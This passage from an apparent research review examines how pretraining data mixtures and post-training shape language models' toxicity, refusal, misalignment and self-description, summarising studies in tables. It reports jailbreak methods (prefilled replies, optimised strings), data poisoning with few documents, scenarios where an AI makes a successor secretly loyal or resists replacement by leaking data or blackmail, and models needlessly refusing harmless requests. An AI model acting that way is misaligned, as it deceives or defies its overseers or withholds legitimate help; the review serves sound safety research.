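The size of the benefit also depends on the test. The researchers steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity during generation. Stronger steering reduces toxicity more but also raises the loss on ordinary text, so models should be compared at equal loss. On ToxiGen, the model trained on 10% 4chan data did far better than the clean model. Its toxicity fell to 16 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model's fell only to 20 at a loss of 2.88. The two were much closer on RealToxicityPrompts, where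 the 4chan model reached 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88.

The result may not extend to refusal. Strong steering reduced the success rate of jailbreaks optimised for each model to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. With 200 prompts, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

### Should a disposition have a threshold?

A disposition such as refusing harmful requests may not need a large share of the data, because it can take far fewer bits to store than a set of biographies. Judging from the rates of correct guessing, the four attributes other than birth date carry about 31 bits per person. That adds up to almost 10 million bits for 320,000 people, because knowing one person's employer does not help predict anyone else's. A rule like "decline requests for weapons" might take very few bits if the model can already recognise such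 requests.

The rule could also apply in every document, whereas each biography is only 1/320,000 of its domain. In the capacity argument, the odds at the threshold are inversely proportional to how often an item comes up within its domain, so the rule's threshold would be hundreds of thousands of times lower, all else being equal.

Some evidence supports this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed a similar, small number of documents to learn a simple conditional behaviour, regardless of those documents' share of the training data. This is still a threshold, but it is a number of documents rather than a share of the data.

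A model's values can also respond to a small share of the data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on a written set of values into about 10% of pretraining documents, which added up to only 0.55% of the tokens. The reflections reduced misaligned choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, but by only about two points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This could be a threshold in model size, but the larger model also had more training, and testing two model sizes with one share of reflections is not enough to show how the effect changes with size. The results do show that a null result from a small proxy model can be misleading for values as well as for facts.

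There are still two reasons to expect thresholds in some dispositions. First, even a compact procedure can have one. Gu and colleagues added examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a corpus of mathematical web pages, and again found a sudden jump as the corpus's share increased. The examples made up less than 0.02% of that corpus, so the threshold was very low as a share of all tokens. Second, a disposition may depend on knowledge that does take up capacity. For example, a model that has never learned what a particular nerve agent is cannot reliably refuse to help make it.

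#### When sources disagree

A pretraining corpus usually contains examples of both a disposition and its opposite, and the model's behaviour may then depend on their relative frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one experiment, all the incorrect solutions followed a consistent false rule. The models had no preference when the two kinds of solution were equally common. They preferred the false solution on 72% of problems when 60% of the training solutions were false, and on 90% of problems when 80% were false.

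In another experiment, the errors were random. The table shows the probability of the correct solution divided by the combined probability of that solution and every error the generator could have produced.

| Random errors per correct solution | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions in the data (%) | 50.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Probability on the correct solution (%) | 56.3 | 44.9 | 36.1 |

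Both responses are gradual, which is encouraging for predicting behaviour with regression. They differ because a consistent falsehood is easier to learn than a random one. A disposition is more like a consistent rule, so how often a model shows it might follow the balance of examples in the corpus fairly closely. However, these models learned only mathematics, and a model that prefers a false solution because it is common is inaccurate rather than dishonest.

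### Would the low doses have predicted the rest?

The table below fits simple formulas to some doses from each sweep and predicts a dose left out of the fit. A log-odds line is a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the measured rate. The capacity curve comes from solving the knapsack argument for the share of facts that a model stores:

recall = c · [1 − (t₀/t)^(1/(α+1))],

where *t* is the odds of the biographies' share (the share divided by one minus the share), t₀ is its value at the threshold, and *c* compares the model's capacity with the information in the biographies. Recall is zero below the threshold and cannot exceed 100%. With α fixed at 0.283, there are two constants to fit.

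| Outcome | Doses fitted | Formula | Dose predicted | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography recall (%) | 10–25% | Log-odds line | 45% | 1.5 | 58.1 |
| Biography recall (%) | 30% and 35% | Log-odds line | 45% | 90 | 58.1 |
| Biography recall (%) | 30% and 35% | Capacity curve | 45% | 56 | 58.1 |
| Fall in toxic generation, C4 (%) | Up to 14% removed | Exponential | 39% removed | 52 | 52 |
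| Fall in toxic generation, the Pile (%) | Up to 9% removed | Exponential | 40% removed | 60 | 31 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 0–20% 4chan | Straight line | 25% | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| ToxiGen toxicity after DPO | 0–10% 4chan | Straight line | 20% | 16 | 29 |
| Problems on which the false rule wins (%) | 50% and 60% false | Log-odds line | 80% false | 94 | 90 |
| Probability on the correct solution (%) | 1 and 2 errors | Log-odds line in ln(errors) | 4 errors | 34 | 36 |

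No regression could have predicted the biography curve from the doses below the threshold, because they showed no trend to fit. Two doses above the threshold were enough to fit the capacity curve, which also predicted 43% recall at a share of 40%, where measured recall was 40.4%. The log-odds line was fitted to the same two doses and predicted badly, so knowing the mechanism helped more than having extra data. The low doses would also have given a misleading estimate of seed variance, which was zero until the models began to learn.

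Toxicity after DPO is hard to extrapolate for a different reason. It fell sharply at the low doses but rose at higher ones. A quadratic through the first three doses does even worse than the straight line, predicting a toxicity of 10 at a share of 20%, because toxicity fell at an increasing rate over those doses. A quadratic fitted to all five doses is accurate to within 1.5 points and puts the lowest toxicity at a share of 14%. Switching to a log-odds regression with one linear term would not help, because its predictions can only rise or only fall. It needs a squared term and doses that extend past the turning point.

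The two filtering curves show that a formula can work on one corpus and fail on another. On C4, each percentage point of text removed cut toxic generation by about the same proportion, but on the Pile the effect levelled off. A stricter filter also removes milder text, so each percentage point need not have the same effect, and the formula's good prediction on C4 may have been partly luck.

Some capability curves also level off. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90% in nine steps, with the total fixed at 21 billion tokens. The average benchmark score improved steadily from 10%, plateaued between 60% and 80%, and peaked at 16.8. A line fitted to the scores at low shares would have predicted continued improvement.

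Testing a straight line takes at least three doses. A curve with a turning point needs at least four, and a threshold needs at least three above it and one below, wherever it lies. Five or six doses are practical for one source, but a swarm varies many sources at once. With 24 domains, a linear regression has 24 coefficients, and a quadratic with every interaction has 300. It would be more practical to run a separate sweep for each of the few domains most likely to affect the behaviour, such as safety discussions, and add curved terms to the regression only for those. Each sweep should include shares well above the one the developer plans to use, and several seeds per dose. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation between seeds of 3.4 points for jailbreaks. With that much variation, a single run per dose could reveal a curve like the one they found after DPO, but would miss one like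 that found after supervised fine-tuning.

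## Pretraining experiments that measure alignment, refusal and self-description

Pretraining experiments on alignment, refusal and self-description usually compare two to five data mixtures, far fewer than a sweep would need, and mostly with one training run per mixture. Some effects are still large enough to show whether a kind of text makes a behaviour more or less common.

### Documents about AI systems

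Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns how to behave as an AI from descriptions of AI systems in its training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model was trained on the unfiltered text. For a second model, the researchers removed almost everything about AI and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. These made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing an aligned action in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them choosing a misaligned one.

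The experiment measures how often each base model picks the misaligned action in two-choice scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and generated about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents for each question. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents.

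| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45 | 40 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misalignment documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Alignment documents added | 9 | 6 |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect. Their effect was about as large on the textbook questions as on the article questions. The textbook questions are a better test, because the model had more or less read the right answers to the article questions thousands of times. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and in many of them the aligned action is to report something to humans or accept a restriction, so a model could score well by learning to prefer such options.

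Removing AI text produced a 14-point fall on article questions, but the loss of stories about dangerous machines may not explain all of it. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including any document that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or the fictional computer HAL 9000, so it also removed neutral and favourable text.

Part of the gap between the baseline and the other models could reflect how well they handle the multiple-choice format. The options appear in both orders, so a model that always picks the first one chooses the misaligned action half the time, as does one that guesses. The baseline model had the strongest bias towards one position. If half of its answers depended only on position, its 45% would mean that it chose the misaligned action in 40% of the other cases. The questions themselves seem clear, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of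 the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

#### How certain the differences are

The standard errors are only one or two percentage points, but they measure only the variation across the eight formats of each question. They don't include variation between training seeds, because the researchers trained each model once. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, which is for jailbreaks but gives a rough idea of the missing error. If it applied here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. The 36-point fall from adding alignment documents is more than seven times that, and the 14-point fall from filtering is almost three times. The 6-point rise from adding misalignment documents is only 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily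 be chance.

Each run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100-class hardware and cost about $35,000, which is why the main comparison has only four conditions with one run each, too few to plot a curve.

On article questions, the synthetic alignment documents lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 2.1, while the synthetic misalignment documents raised them by only 0.2. One plausible reason is that ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so more of them add little. Another is that many alignment documents describe the AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it, which shows the model both options and which one to take. The misalignment model's rate of misaligned choices also fell during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents in its training data had not changed. This fall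 is unexplained, and without a second run, nobody can tell whether it would happen again.

#### When the model reads the documents

Tice and colleagues also trained models with synthetic documents added only late in training. For some models, the documents were added during midtraining and again made up about 1% of the tokens. For others, they made up half of an extra one-billion-token stage after midtraining. Both groups were trained on about 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the models trained on them throughout.

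| Misaligned choices (%) | No documents | Throughout | Midtraining only | Extra final stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment documents, article questions | 44.7 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Alignment documents, textbook questions | 39.6 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Misalignment documents, article questions | 44.7 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 73.5 |
| Misalignment documents, textbook questions | 39.6 | 40.1 | 59.8 | 67.9 |

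The late documents had a larger effect in every comparison, although there were less than a tenth as many of them. This ordering does not fully hold after post-training. The misalignment documents now have a clear effect, including on textbook questions, which makes the direction of that effect much more certain than the 6-point rise did.

This is a serious problem for a regression that uses each domain's share of the whole training run. When misalignment documents made up 0%, 0.1% and 1% of all tokens, the rates on article questions were 45%, 67–74% and 51%, respectively. A curve fitted to these results would show a harmful effect that mostly disappears as the documents' share increases. The regression would need separate weights for each stage of training.

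Checkpoints saved during midtraining provide the closest thing to a dose curve. Models usually reached their final misalignment rate early in that stage, so a smaller dose might work about as well. But midtraining also taught the models to answer multiple-choice questions, so a checkpoint's misalignment rate reflects that learning as well as the dose.

The content of the documents also mattered. In another comparison, Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents with fiction, such as public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion. The stories made up 1–2% of midtraining and reduced misaligned choices far less than the scenario documents did. The scenario documents may have worked better because they resemble the test, or because the stories contained too little about AI behaviour. Either way, "positive text about AI" is too broad a category to treat as one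 domain with one coefficient.

### Refusal and harmful output

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the harmful text in the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the risks. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, turned those dialogues into moral lessons, and inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful text. When given the beginning of a harmful text, the resulting base model continued it harmfully 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a base model with standard pretraining.

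This comparison changed several things at once, so Maini and colleagues also added the ingredients one at a time to see which mattered. They tested the resulting models after safety training followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, because the main models all had attack success rates close to zero right after safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning (%) |
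|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8 |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |

Moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than refusal dialogues (8.5) or rewritten pages (10.2), so the paper's figures do not support its claim that the lessons produced the largest gain. The order of the steps could also affect these figures. The moral lessons were derived from the refusal dialogues, so they might have lowered the rate much more in a model that had not already been trained on the dialogues. Testing this would require a model trained on the lessons but not the dialogues.

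Removing harmful pages seemed to make the model less safe, whereas Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI made their models choose the misaligned action less often. The first result is weak evidence because it rests on a 5-point difference between single runs, but Li and colleagues likewise found that toxic text can help a model after detoxification. Removing text about AI leaves a model fewer examples of bad AI behaviour to imitate, while a model trained without harmful text may not recognise a harmful request. Applying a filtering result to another experiment therefore requires knowing what the filter removed and what the test measured.

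#### Starting the safety data later

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the beginning of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data but introduced them after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the safety data from 20% or 60% onward produced the least harmful output, and the model that never received it produced the most.

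Starting later also means training on less safety data. If safety data made up a constant share of the text once it was introduced, the model that started 60% of the way through training saw only 40% as much as the one that started from the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter because more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. The same pattern could appear without any effect of timing if the effect of safety data reversed beyond some amount, as it did for 4chan data. A clean test would vary only the timing and keep the total amount fixed. The late-stage models of Tice and colleagues come closer to this, since both groups trained on about 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, although the documents were much more concentrated in the extra stage.

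The best starting point also depended on how the model generated text. Starting at 0% worked best with SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops continuations likely to lead to the warning marker. The ranking of mixtures can therefore change with the decoding method.

#### Labels inside the text

*Beyond Safe Data* leaves the sources unchanged and adds labels to the text. The researchers split each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier marked each one as safe or unsafe. They inserted an end-of-text marker after unsafe segments so the model could learn to stop. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. As mentioned earlier, these labels lowered the base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%. A version that also added short hints connecting the segments reached 1.0%. Some of this reduction may come from the model ending its text early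 instead of refusing with an explanation.

These tests used the same prompts that Maini and colleagues had released for base models, yet the two ordinary base models had very different attack success rates, 9.9% and 44%. Both have 1.7 billion parameters and the same architecture, but their training data and training length differ, and the researchers may have scored the output differently. The attack success rate clearly doesn't carry over between such set-ups, though the direction of a safety effect may.

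The researchers also varied how often the labels appear, using 360-million-parameter models. For each model, they used the same label frequency in pretraining and fine-tuning. They then tried two attacks on the finished models. In one, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant reply. In the other, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing.

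| Unsafe replies (%), by maximum segment length | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker starts the reply | 21.2 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 33.0 |
| Optimised string, DirectHarm4 prompts | 4.4 | 29.8 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Optimised string, AdvBench prompts | 0.7 | 22.0 | 30.7 | 23.8 |

The most frequent labels did best on all three tests, but the other three frequencies had no consistent order. On the DirectHarm4 prompts, the rarest labels did almost as well as the most frequent ones. The results support using frequent labels. Four frequencies would be enough to show a simple curve if the results were precise, but each appears to have been tested in only one run, so the shape of the curve is still largely unclear.

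An experiment with invented drugs shows why removing a domain may not remove the behaviour associated with it. The training text contained statements in two directions, such as "drug B leads to heart failure" and "heart failure can be caused by drug B". The researchers counted only the second kind as harmful, because it tells a user how to cause an injury. After they removed these statements, the trained model still gave harmful answers to 31% of attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the reply. It had apparently inferred the harmful direction from the harmless text. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. In a regression, the harmful domain would have a weight of zero in both filtered mixtures, so only the weights of other domains could explain the difference.

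#### The cost in needless refusals

The evidence is mixed on whether safety data in pretraining causes needless refusals. Maini and colleagues tested finished models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals. Sam and colleagues found that starting the safety data earlier slightly improved compliance with ordinary requests. However, *Beyond Safe Data* reports that the released model from *Safety Pretraining* answered 88.7% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary baseline and 96.0% for the model with safety labels. The released model refused, for example, to write a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan.

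The five-point gap between the released model and the baseline amounts to 15 requests. The released model was also trained on six times as much pretraining text and had different post-training, so its safety data may not explain the gap. The comparison by Sam and colleagues is more informative because their models had the same post-training, but it used a different range of conditions. Developers so far have little evidence for predicting needless refusals from the mixture, even whether it will increase or reduce them.

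### Self-description

Tice and colleagues tested their base models on TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice personality questions. Each question states that the model is an AI and asks how it would respond in a situation such as a user wanting to destroy someone's business in revenge. Two of the four answers indicate a high level of the trait being measured, and two indicate a low level.

The model trained on alignment documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the unfiltered model and the model trained on misalignment documents. The models hardly differed on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. The documents therefore mainly changed the model's answers about how it would behave in morally charged situations. Post-training removed most of these differences.

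The model trained without AI text scored higher on the negative traits than the unfiltered model, although it chose the misaligned action less often in the scenarios. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Removing AI text therefore improved one measure of alignment and worsened the other, so a regression fitted to one could not be used to predict the other.

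A simpler kind of self-description is the name a model gives for itself or its developer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collected cases in which models got this wrong. Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. A model from the Chinese company iFlytek appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, which iFlytek attributed to a common dataset containing links to OpenAI's developer pages. In tests for *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one.

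The training data is a likely cause, since text about well-known assistants and transcripts of their replies are common online. But nobody varied the data in these cases, and the transcripts could have entered during post-training instead. *Just Ask* suggests fine-tuning data as the source. In principle, researchers could easily test the effect of pretraining data by varying the share of one assistant's transcripts in the mixture, applying the same post-training to every model, and counting how often each model claims that assistant's name. This would be a good first test of whether a regression can predict a propensity, because the outcome is easy to score and the expected direction is obvious.

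### Honesty

Honesty is the hardest of the three outcomes to study this way. Some of Tice and colleagues' scenarios are about deception, but the main results combine these with scenarios about power-seeking, resisting shutdown and other topics. Choosing an honest action from a list also does not show whether the model's own statements match what it represents as true.

Changes to pretraining can easily alter a model's accuracy, which would distort an honesty test that counts every false statement as dishonest. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, models that received safety data from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 5.8% for those that received it after 60% of training. On such a test, the first group would score as more honest even if both groups always said what they believed.

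Ren and colleagues' method would avoid this mistake because it compares a model's claims under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It requires models that answer consistently when asked the same thing in several ways, which small base models may not do. Researchers would probably have to apply it after post-training, and report accuracy and evasive replies alongside the rate of lying.

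### What a few mixtures can establish

Two conditions are enough to establish the direction of an effect if the effect is much larger than the noise and nothing else differs between them, though the second requirement is often harder to meet. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals after training on documents, and 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. However, the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens on the subject and the answers only 0.19 million. The comparison shows which training procedure worked better, but not whether the format or the amount of text made the difference.

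How the rate of misaligned choices changes with the share of alignment documents is still almost completely unknown. Tice and colleagues' base models, trained on unfiltered text, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time with no alignment documents and 9% when these made up 1% of the data. Several curves fit these two points equally well but predict different rates at a share of 0.5%. A straight line predicts 27%, and a straight line in log-odds predicts 22%. If the effect levels off early, the rate could already be 9%, and if there is a threshold at 0.8%, it would still be 45%.

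Measuring an interaction between two changes requires at least four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Tice and colleagues have all four for filtering and alignment documents, because they also added alignment documents to the filtered text. The table compares the measured rates with those expected if the two effects added up in log-odds.

| Alignment documents and filtering combined | Predicted misaligned choices (%) | Measured (%) |
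|---|---|---|
| Throughout, article questions | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Throughout, textbook questions | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Midtraining only, article questions | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Extra final stage only, article questions | 0.5 | 2.8 |

For documents spread throughout training, adding the effects in percentage points would have predicted rates below zero. The log-odds predictions are off by less than 1.5 points, which is encouraging for the logistic regression described earlier. They are less accurate for the extra final stage, where the combined model did worse than the model with alignment documents alone. At rates this low, a two-point difference could be seed variance, so the result does not establish an interaction. Even a clear result would cover only one pair of changes, while 24 domains have 276 pairs.

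No known study uses regression across many pretraining mixtures to predict refusal, honesty or self-description from mixture weights. Chang and colleagues measured refusal across many data recipes, but they treated the recipes as separate categories instead of using mixture weights as predictors. Hamidieh and colleagues did regress on mixture weights, but their outcomes were capability benchmarks. Tice and colleagues list the scaling behaviour of safety interventions in pretraining as an open question.

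Cost is a large part of the reason. Training a model like those of Tice and colleagues takes 20,000 processor-hours, so a swarm of 38 would take 760,000 hours and cost about $1.3 million. Varying only the last billion tokens, which make up less than 0.2% of a full run, would be far cheaper. Each extra model might take around 40 hours, plus testing, so researchers could afford to try many doses and combinations of documents. But all the models would share one pretraining run, so the sweep would miss the variation between runs. It would also measure the effect of documents placed at the end of training, which can differ greatly from the effect of the same kind of documents spread throughout.

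## Post-training between the mixture and the measured behaviour

Identical post-training can change the rate of a behaviour by very different amounts in similar models, and it sometimes reverses their order. Measuring base models is therefore not enough to predict how assistants behave. If post-training shifted every model's rate by the same amount in log-odds, a developer could fit a regression to base models and apply a single correction.

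### Models that match until preference training

Lu and colleagues changed only the last part of pretraining. They trained six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 49 billion tokens, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source: educational web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational texts, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contains harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of replies. The table shows average results for two of the models on three sets of harmful requests.

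| Harmful requests refused (%) | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| After DPO | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| Refusal lost in DPO (points) | 32.2 | 24.0 |

DPO trained the model to give helpful replies, and as a side effect it refused less often. The safety text reduced this drop in refusals by 8.2 points overall, ranging from 3.3 points on AdvBench to 16.2 on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

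A developer who tested the models before DPO would have missed this. At that stage, the safety model refused slightly less than the web model, and the two scored within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following. Differences in refusal rate across all six models were barely significant, with an analysis of variance giving F = 3.3 against a 5% threshold of 3.1. After DPO, F rose to 16.4.

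The result comes from three seeds for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but apparently only one run of each 500-million-token window. The standard deviation of 0.9 points on the protection therefore leaves out some of the variation between training runs. The missing variation is probably small, because all the models share the first 49 billion tokens, and Chang and colleagues found that models from a single pretraining run behave very similarly.

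It would have been hard to guess which sources protect refusals. Mathematical text and the other web text did not protect them. Discussions of how AI should behave had almost no overall effect, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Synthetic educational texts helped on some tests, and after DPO the model trained on them had a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety model's.

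The safety model also kept more of its needless refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of mostly harmless prompts that look harmful, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web model's. A classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. The ranking of the six models on tests of stated values and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed with the scoring method.

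#### The same two models under other recipes

Lu and colleagues also tried human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies, and reinforcement learning on two arithmetic tasks.

| Post-training after supervised fine-tuning | Refusal lost, web text last | Refusal lost, safety text last | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original preference pairs | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
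| DPO, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

The safety model lost less refusal than the web model in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied. It lost about a quarter less under both versions of DPO and 42–64% less under reinforcement learning. The Chatbot Arena run was also shorter, at about 160 steps instead of 469.

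The final refusal rates matter more than the losses for someone fitting a regression. The safety model's rate was 1.3 points below the web model's after supervised fine-tuning, 1.0 point above it after DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, and 6.9 points above it after DPO on the original pairs. A coefficient fitted under one post-training recipe could therefore have the wrong sign under another.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar dependence in an artificial setting. The researchers raised the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned the models on misaligned answers in a narrow area and measured how far the misalignment spread. With the easiest task, it spread to 15–18% of answers in other areas regardless of the pretraining share. With the hardest task, it spread to about 7% of answers at the lowest pretraining share and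 15% at the highest.

### Order and dose

Lu and colleagues tested whether safety text has to come last by training two more models on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. The two models have identical mixture weights, which is another reason to give a regression separate weights for each stage of training.

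The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues is consistent with this. They varied when safety data entered pretraining but always kept it in until the end, so they tested how early it should start. The benefit of starting later was clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless data, which is another case where post-training revealed a difference between pretraining mixtures.

The protection also shrank as the final window became a smaller fraction of the training before it.

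| Tokens before the 500-million-token window | Window as a share of those tokens (%) | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02 | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099 | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125 | about 0.5 |

These figures include test prompts that overlap with the safety text, which is why the first is 9.1 instead of 8.2. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true protection at that dose could easily be zero.

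The models also become more mature down the table, so dose is not the only difference between them. After 4 trillion tokens, the web model still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so there was much less loss of refusals to prevent. A better test of dose keeps the early model and shortens the window. In that test, 50 million tokens of safety text (0.1%) had a clear effect and 5 million (0.01%) had almost none. Dose therefore matters, but the share needed may differ between an early model and a fully trained one.

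If protection depends on the relative dose of safety text, a model like Olmo 3 would need about 59 billion tokens of it, or 1% of its pretraining mix. That is more than half the size of its midtraining data.

### Alignment documents after post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Both stages included safety examples. The table shows how often the post-trained models chose the misaligned action on article questions. The last column gives the results with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless.

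| Synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, no system prompt (%) | Misaligned choices, with system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| None, and AI text removed | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Alignment, throughout | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Alignment, extra final stage only | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 44.6 | 42.3 |
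| Misalignment, extra final stage only | 45.7 | 42.6 |

The benefit of alignment documents persisted after post-training. With the system prompt, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

The effect of the misalignment documents is harder to explain. The model trained on them throughout was slightly worse than the baseline before post-training but clearly better afterwards, at 21% against 34%. The same reversal appeared on the textbook questions and with every system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, as in the 4chan experiment. But models that saw misalignment documents only late in training ended up worse than the baseline, so exposure alone isn't enough. Those models saw less than a tenth as many of the documents, which may have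 been too few to help.

Seed variance could also contribute to the 12.6-point reversal. The two late models share the baseline's pretraining run, while the model trained on misalignment documents throughout had its own. The reversal is about 2.6 times the standard error of 4.8 points estimated earlier for the difference between two single runs. It is probably real, but confirming it would require a second pretraining run.

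Base-model scores still partly predict how the finished assistants behave. Across the 11 models in the experiment, including three that combined filtering with alignment documents, the base and final rates (with the system prompt) have a rank correlation of 0.79. Almost all of that correlation comes from the large gap between models with alignment documents and models without them. Among the six models with alignment documents, the correlation is −0.14. A developer could therefore use base-model scores to decide whether to include such documents, but not how to include them.

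Post-training sometimes undid part of the improvement. The model that saw alignment documents only in the extra final stage chose the misaligned action about 1% of the time as a base model and 9–15% of the time after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since the safety examples in post-training were about misuse and toxicity, while the test is about deception and power-seeking. More relevant examples might have preserved more of the improvement.

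### The same documents before reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of alignment documents and another on the same amount of misalignment documents, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

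The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions written by Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on textbook questions. The alignment and misalignment models scored about the same on most of the seven chat evaluations, which covered deception, harmful advice and other topics. The exceptions were a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, in which the alignment model did better, and a benchmark about concern for human well-being, on which the misalignment model did better. The three models' averages did not differ significantly on tests where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats.

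In every chat evaluation, models trained on either alignment or misalignment documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that making alignment a more prominent topic may help, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaves. If so, both kinds of documents would have coefficients of the same sign in a regression on these evaluations, and it would be wrong to treat them as opposites.

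Leaving out safety training makes the effect of the documents easier to isolate, but it also makes the experiment less like how real assistants are trained. The experiment cannot show whether alignment documents would have made safety training more effective, as the work of Lu and colleagues suggests they might.

### Midtraining paired with matching fine-tuning

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this combination directly. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. The researchers wrote one about self-preservation, trained models on synthetic documents discussing it, and then fine-tuned them on short conversations that follow it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data.

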